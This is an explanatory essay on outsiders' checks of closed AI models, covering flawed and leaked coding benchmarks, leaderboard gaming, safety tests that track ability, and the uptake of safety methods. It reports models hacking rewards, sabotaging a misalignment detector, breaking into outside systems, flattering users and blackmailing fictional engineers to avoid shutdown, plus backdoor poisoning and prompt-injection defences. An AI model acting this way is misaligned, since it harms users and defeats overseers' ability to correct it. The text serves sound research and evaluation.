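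It is harder to know whether findings from the analog would apply to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found a way to suppress a planted bad behaviour in a very small model and transferred the method to a larger one. In one case, the behaviour's frequency fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. But the largest model steered in these experiments had only 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model could have dangerous abilities that its analog lacks.

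Free or subsidised access would let academics test newer closed models directly. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for it, or that developers subsidise it. Simple experiments needn't be expensive. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $30 to $450 on each of the five studies they reran. Tests of agents that work for hours would cost far more. Money from funders would leave researchers more independent than subsidies from the company they are studying, but it wouldn't guarantee access to everything they need. Companies' safety filters can block legitimate questions in biology and chemistry, and an ordinary account gives no access to the usage data that some safety studies require.

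## How benchmarks made by researchers become targets for companies

Outsiders can still check a closed model with a benchmark, but a popular benchmark tends to get worse with use. Researchers publish a test that current models mostly fail. Companies start reporting their scores, which gives their engineers a target. The engineers may collect training data that resembles the test, or keep whichever version of a model does best on it. The questions may also leak into the training text. Scores rise until the gaps between the leading models are smaller than the test's errors, and researchers have to write a harder test.

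Once companies target a benchmark, a high score can mean that the models improved, that they learned the test, or both. The history of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, is unusually well documented because OpenAI twice checked what its scores meant.

### SWE-bench

Older programming tests mostly asked for a few self-contained lines of code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *SWE-bench* to be closer to a programmer's job. The team, mostly at Princeton, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it fixed a reported problem and it altered the project's own tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

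In each task, a model gets the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix edits about 33. The model's fix must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus a median of 51 others that check whether it broke anything.

Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human programmer had edited. Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 similar tasks from 37 other projects, so developers had training material from the start. To check for contamination, they compared results on tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 did about equally well on both, which they found promising,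 but with scores this low, some memorising could easily have gone undetected.

OpenAI released a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, called SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some problem reports were too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. Companies soon made SWE-bench Verified a standard part of their model launches.

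By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a good fix that used a different name would fail. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models had almost no room left for legitimate improvement.

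The models had also trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, it recalled an option from a later version of the software that the tests required but the problem report did not. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three reproduced some original fixes or details of problem reports word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID.

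OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It still believes the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress in its early days. That seems right, because the flaws matter most in comparisons between models only a few points apart, which are unfortunately the comparisons companies advertise.

### The replacement lasted less than five months

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the feature that the model was supposed to add. One task was to add a way to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another, the project's programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" mean the same as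 "is one of", and the benchmark's tests had kept the mistake, so a correct solution would fail.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher checking their work, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate team of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

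If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain some of this, but the engineers gave that as the main flaw in only 9.4% of the tasks. The model must also have passed some tests that required unstated details or had other faults. It may have inferred the details from the surrounding code or memorized them in training, although OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in Verified.

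These mistakes can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses coding scores under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, and acknowledges that a flawed test can distort the case for a model's safety.

OpenAI named no successor to SWE-bench Pro. It asked for new tests that experienced programmers write specifically for models, instead of tests that researchers adapt from old projects. It had already praised privately written tests such as its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private questions are less likely to leak, but they are expensive and outsiders can't inspect them. The LessWrong audit needed no permission because the tasks were public. If companies come to rely on private tests, academics will lose one of their few inexpensive ways to check a company's claims.

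AI has made it easier to check benchmarks for flaws. The LessWrong audit quoted Claude's analysis of individual tasks, and OpenAI used agents built on its own Codex. University researchers could use similar tools to check a benchmark before releasing it, instead of leaving companies to find the flaws two years later.

### From a student project to a company

Chatbot Arena avoids leaked questions by getting new ones from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using Bradley-Terry, a model of preferences that developers also use in RLHF.

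Arena, as the company is now called, describes its origin as a "PhD research experiment" at Berkeley. The project belonged to the research collective LMSYS and moved to its own website in September 2024, partly to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It became a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and then raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. That September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Nine months later, The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million.

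Arena earns money from developers whose models it ranks. It has promised to remain neutral and never to put revenue ahead of trust or good science. Its best-known controversy began before it sold anything, so the conflict of interest can't fully explain it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of the Arena's head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that several companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

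Companies also got useful data from the Arena, including prompts that showed what voters ask. Google and OpenAI together received an estimated 40% of the data. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helped by training a model on different mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. An AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain with human voters could differ, but the experiment shows how a developer can raise a benchmark score without making a model much better in general.

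Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models in the Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than rival companies' models.

### How much luck is in the best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, because each variant is tested by a different set of users. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the variant's true score.

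To calculate the average size of this luck, measure each error in standard errors and assume that errors follow the normal distribution. Let φ(x) be the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) the chance that one variant's error is below x. Any of the N variants could come first with an error of x, and the other N − 1 must then all be lower. The average error of the winner is

$$E_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

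This gives:

| Variants tested | Average error of the best score (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard errors too high on average. Most of this inflation comes from the first few variants, and going from 27 to 50 adds only another quarter of a standard error.

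Singh and colleagues checked this on the real Arena by secretly entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the one that noise has raised.

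LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. By the table above, 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, and standard errors shrink as votes accumulate. The advantage is therefore largest just after a launch, when there are few votes and a lot of press coverage. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

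New votes remove luck, but they can't correct for a model that a company has tailored to the voters. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which confused people who had tried it and didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". More votes would only have confirmed that voters liked that version. LMArena thinks it is good that testing helps companies find their best models. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply avoided the main problem, that letting companies try dozens of models and publish the best score encourages them to game the ranking.

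LMArena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for. The rule may well have been the same for everyone, but few academic laboratories have as many as 27 versions of a model to test.

The figure of two standard errors assumes that the variants' errors are independent, which is reasonable in the Arena, where each variant meets different users. On a fixed test, every variant answers the same questions, and similar models tend to get the same ones wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 variants with such related errors can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed tests,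 and found that in 391 of them the lead was too small to count as evidence that the higher model was better, even if nobody had hidden any variants. Readers therefore have more reason to ignore a difference of one place than to worry about how the company achieved it.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Another problem with safety benchmarks is that scores may rise just because models are becoming more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities, tried to measure how often this happens.

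They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each test on the same scale. They then looked for the weights that, when used to combine a model's 12 scores into one, would spread the models out as much as possible. If B is the table of scores, with one row per model, the weights w and the resulting ability scores s are

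$$w=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\mathrm{Var}(Bw),\qquad s=Bw$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability, ranked them again by each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, for m models whose two ranks differ by d<sub>i</sub>, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

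Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

Ren and colleagues arranged every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model. Some of their results were:

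| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
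| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get a model to misbehave | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so several safety tests tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary ability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. The researchers called this "safetywashing" and noted that other researchers applying for safety grants have a similar temptation.

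People sometimes misuse a benchmark by ignoring its instructions. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 0.77 with models' ability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Companies have also used a test meant for safety research to promote their models' abilities. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was intended to help researchers learn to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with ability, and developers now use them to advertise how much science their models know.

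The way a test combines its measurements can also hide the difference between safety and ability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In this simple version, the first model gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. The first does better only because it is more accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20.

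#### When more ability does make a model safer

Some harms come from incompetence, so general progress can make models safer in some ways. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous wrong answers, which helps patients whether or not the improvement came from a safety team. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they don't think general progress makes AI safer overall, because it also gives models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves.

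That is good advice for deciding which research to fund, but a customer choosing a model for a hospital should still want one that scores high for truthfulness. A test that tracks ability can also help safety researchers if they apply a safety method to one model and compare its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule like this would hold once a test became popular, because developers would face too much pressure to raise the score by any available means.

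The correlations don't establish causes either. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would make ability and safety rise together even if neither caused the other. The weapons result is close to automatic, because WMDP gives a model a worse safety score for answering more questions correctly.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and applying them to current models would require repeating the analysis. Ren and colleagues suspected that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs had measured something distinct from ability until models improved. They recommended that anyone publishing a safety test should report its correlation with ability, and that developers should recheck the tests they use as training methods change.

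### Which safety tests catch on

A safety test can help only if people can run it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined all 31 benchmarks they could find on jailbreaks, invented facts, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. The benchmark papers appeared between ChatGPT's launch and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark, and the study used the better result.

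Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. Another 29% ran after the researchers fixed something, often a mismatched software version or a reference to a missing file, and 10% never ran. The rest had no code to run. The code did not get noticeably better over the two years.

Chu and colleagues measured a benchmark's popularity by its citations per day, excluding self-citations. Popularity had a correlation of 0.71 with the citation record of the benchmark's most prominent author. Benchmarks with working code got more citations than those with no code, but neither well-written code nor an author from a company made a detectable difference. Famous researchers may attract attention to mediocre tests, or they may write better ones, and the study can't separate these explanations. Citations are a weak measure of use, since researchers often cite a test without running it, and a company can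 run one without citing it.

Faulty benchmark code can make published results hard to compare. Several benchmarks called OpenAI's models through the company's Python library without specifying which version they needed. Version 1.0 changed how the library worked, which could stop older code from running. Each research group then had to make its own repairs, so two papers that report scores on the same safety benchmark may have run slightly different tests.

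## Whether safety findings reach deployed models

Citations are a weak measure of whether companies use safety research, so it is better to trace individual findings from the first paper to a deployed model. For closed models, nearly all the evidence of use comes from what developers choose to disclose. Anthropic discloses more than most developers about its safety testing, so it appears in most of the documented cases. Other companies may use more of this research than outsiders know.

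### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues, most of them outside the AI companies, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on a selected set. In a second version of the data, the users explained that they wanted insecure code for a class. The model trained on this version did not give malicious answers, although the code was equally insecure.

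OpenAI had repeated and extended the result by June. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on bad advice generated for any of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, had the same effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o advised a user who needed quick money to rob a bank. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model gets only a score for each answer and has no malicious text to copy. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model already contained something like a malicious character, and that training on bad answers brought it out.

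The misalignment was easy to undo in these experiments. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), further training the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0%.

Researchers have also reproduced the effect in open-weight models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. Such predictions could eventually help developers choose what to test.

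A developer could avoid the problem in most of these experiments by not training on deliberately bad answers, but reward hacking is harder to avoid. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study Anthropic published in late 2025. The researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals and hide them. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not on programming tasks.

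OpenAI had found a milder effect in its experiments, where reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make the model broadly malicious. Anthropic's model was also given hints about how to cheat, so the study shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat but doesn't measure how often a model would learn this unaided.

### Inoculation prompting

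Anthropic's remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers instruct the model in the training data to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. One group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), came mainly from outside the companies, including from University College London and the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code, but the broad misalignment nearly disappeared. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention bad behaviour had no such effect.

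Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making bad answers less surprising. Training reduces the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the answer in the data. If a model would write a particular piece of insecure code 1% of the time unprompted but 50% of the time when told to be malicious, the loss is 4.61 without the instruction and 0.69 with it. With the instruction, changing the model's general character can therefore reduce the loss much less. In one test of this idea, they taught a small Qwen model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations. This explanation would also account for Betley and colleagues' classroom result, because a request for insecure code makes insecure code unsurprising.

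In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic staff, tested the method on cheating, toxicity, flattery and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. With two of the four instructions, a model trained entirely on cheating answers wrote more correct programs than it had before training. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The groups agreed on a shared name and coordinated their release, according to a forum post also titled *Inoculation prompting*.

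Anthropic was using inoculation prompting before either paper came out. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's testing published that November, Anthropic wrote that it had used the method in "a significant subset of our coding environments" since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, whose system card it published in May. The Opus 4.5 card cites the two October papers, but they came out too late to have inspired the practice. Betley and colleagues' classroom experiment, which appeared three months before Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, could have inspired it, but Anthropic may also have had the idea independently.

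This is strong evidence that a safety method reached production quickly, but weaker evidence that academic research led to its adoption. Still, publication gave other developers a tested method and some knowledge of when it fails. Both papers tested the method only in supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic was using it in reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's late-2025 study filled an important gap in the evidence.

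It is harder to tell how much the method helped. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 4.1. On coding tasks chosen because earlier models had often cheated on them, its rate fell from 14% to zero, and on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it fell from 80% to 55%. Inoculation may not explain these drops, because it is meant to stop cheating from spreading into worse behaviour, not to stop the cheating itself, and Anthropic changed other things between the two models.

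In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that had been mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, and added tests for the same behaviour. To investigate the cause, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward-hacking model, Hacker-Opus. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the incidents. They still recommend inoculation prompting, but only alongside close monitoring and efforts to find flaws in training environments. The incidents don't prove that inoculation failed, because it might have prevented something worse.

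Later research has found more limits to inoculation. The instructions tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out the bad behaviour at all, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. This matters because Wichers and colleagues had found that the more strongly an instruction brings out a behaviour, the better it usually inoculates against it.

Screening the training data may not be enough either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. In November, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect on its own could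 create a hidden backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data. Developers should therefore be wary of assuming that clean data will repair a model as it did in OpenAI's experiment.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders took longer to reach product testing, and their value there is less certain. A language model's internal activity is hard to read because each number in it can play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites this activity as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. In a common version, if the vector *x* is the model's activity at one layer, feature *i* has strength f<sub>i</sub> and direction d<sub>i</sub>:

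$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of d<sub>i</sub> to its activity.

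Two papers published in autumn 2023 applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, came largely from outside the major companies, and *Towards Monosemanticity* came from Anthropic. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to their own leading models.

OpenAI used it to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice:

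1. They measured how much each of 2.1 million features had strengthened on a set of test questions, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making the model too incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction and found that the same features could reduce the bad behaviour.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature.

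A feature that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters had an especially strong effect. It sometimes showed that a training run was going wrong before ordinary tests did, and OpenAI proposed using such features for early warning.

Google DeepMind had become less optimistic by then. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. A linear probe, which simply learns a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

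Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, but an autoencoder might reveal a change they had not thought to look for. Anthropic used an autoencoder this way when auditing Claude Opus 4.5. For each of several tests, its researchers inspected the ten features that had strengthened most between stages of post-training. On tests involving blackmail and sabotage, features for storytelling had grown stronger and some features for harmful content had grown weaker. This could mean that Claude increasingly treated the tests as fiction, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring, but Anthropic called the significance unclear. Anthropic also monitored chosen features during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or for awareness of being tested.

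The method's use in a pre-release audit, about two years after the first papers, is well documented. There is much less evidence that the method changed a release decision. Anthropic's audits also failed to anticipate the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, although that was a failure of the whole process.

Researchers still used sparse autoencoders in 2026. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's approach to four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in normal models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal. The Bonn-based group then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Only OpenAI could do the same for GPT-4o, because the model's weights are not public.

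Methods simpler than autoencoders remain competitive for some purposes. The Llama experiment on risky financial advice used a single direction for honesty, with no autoencoder, and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o withdrawal

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was a known problem long before it caused a public failure. Anthropic researchers measured it in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) followed up on this work and found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. Human raters and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so any company that trained on human feedback had reason to check for it.

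On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

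OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of these results. Its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems, but its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other metrics looked good. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score nearly two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI started testing for the problem within about four months of the public embarrassment over GPT-4o's sycophancy, after at least 18 months of published warnings.

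The missing test would have been cheap, so cost can't explain the delay. A more likely reason is that users approve of sycophancy, so it looks like success on the measures a company usually watches. A later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), supports this. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it, but they rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Companies therefore can't rely on user satisfaction to reveal the harm.

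AI agents may make it easier to use published remedies. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 agents look for ways to fix failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agents mostly settled on methods from the research literature and improved them. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. Within 60 hours the agents had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The experiment doesn't show that the released model used any of the agents' proposals.

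### Agent security

Companies have left some academic safety proposals unused. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared research on securing AI agents with 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They looked at defences in which people take some part, even if only by stating the task, and counted the papers and products for each type as of April 2026:

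| Defence | How it works | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Labels on data and tools limit how the agent may use them | 8 | 0 |
| Runtime approval | The user approves individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Intent anchoring | Software checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |
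| Scope configuration | The user limits which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |

Policy specification had the most papers in Wang, Li and Tian's counts, which contradicts their description of the two unused types as the most heavily studied. Two-thirds of the products used policy specification, but even there, academics and companies favoured different designs. Most of the papers proposed separate software to enforce the rules, while several products relied partly on instructions that an attacker could get the model to ignore.

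They argue that companies have learned from experience to trust people more than automated checks. A language model used to check another model can be vulnerable to the same attack, and a request like "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files an agent may open. But people are unreliable too, because one coding task can produce dozens of requests for approval, and users start to approve them without reading them. A system called RTBAS asks for approval only when an action seems risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, yet none of the 21 products had adopted this approach.

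The zeros may partly reflect timing. The oldest of the eight trust-labelling papers came out in September 2024, only 19 months before the count, while the typical delay for the pre-training methods that Barnett found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 was between two and four years. Wang, Li and Tian also relied on public documentation, so they could have missed defences that companies don't disclose. Some of the "academic" proposals came from companies, so even a company's own researchers may struggle to get a safety proposal into a product. For example, Google DeepMind researchers helped develop CaMeL, a trust-labelling system that could guarantee security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation.

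### Working with companies

Outsiders can sometimes study a model earlier by working with its developer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, studied versions of o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. Outsiders could not have done this alone, because OpenAI doesn't release those versions. OpenAI's involvement brings the finding to people who can change the training, but it isn't evidence that they have changed it.

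Government testers also get early access. The UK's AI Security Institute spent eight days in November 2025 testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would sabotage safety research, and found none. The model mentioned less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, but was slightly better at recognising a test when asked. The institute warned that its tests covered only a limited set of scenarios. Testing began on 13 November, and Anthropic had published the model's system card by 24 November, which would have left little time to fix a serious problem.

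Companies can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Anthropic found some sycophancy in nearly all the models it examined from both companies. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that sharing methods and incidents would help safety techniques spread, but that fear of competition law may discourage it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an arrangement for its members to share information. Few details are public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed any model.

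### What seems to favour uptake

Inoculation prompting required only a change to the text of training prompts, and it addressed an existing problem at Anthropic, whose earlier Claude models often cheated on coding tasks. The company also had a commercial reason to act, because customers who pay for working code don't want a model that fakes it. Trust labelling, by contrast, requires users or developers to classify data and tools, and it can block legitimate work.

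Companies don't always act on a safety finding just because doing so is inexpensive. Visible failures seem to matter more. OpenAI had no sycophancy test until users complained, and Anthropic added tests after its models broke into outside systems. Failures inside the company can also prompt changes. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that these results had made it clear its safety training needed to improve.

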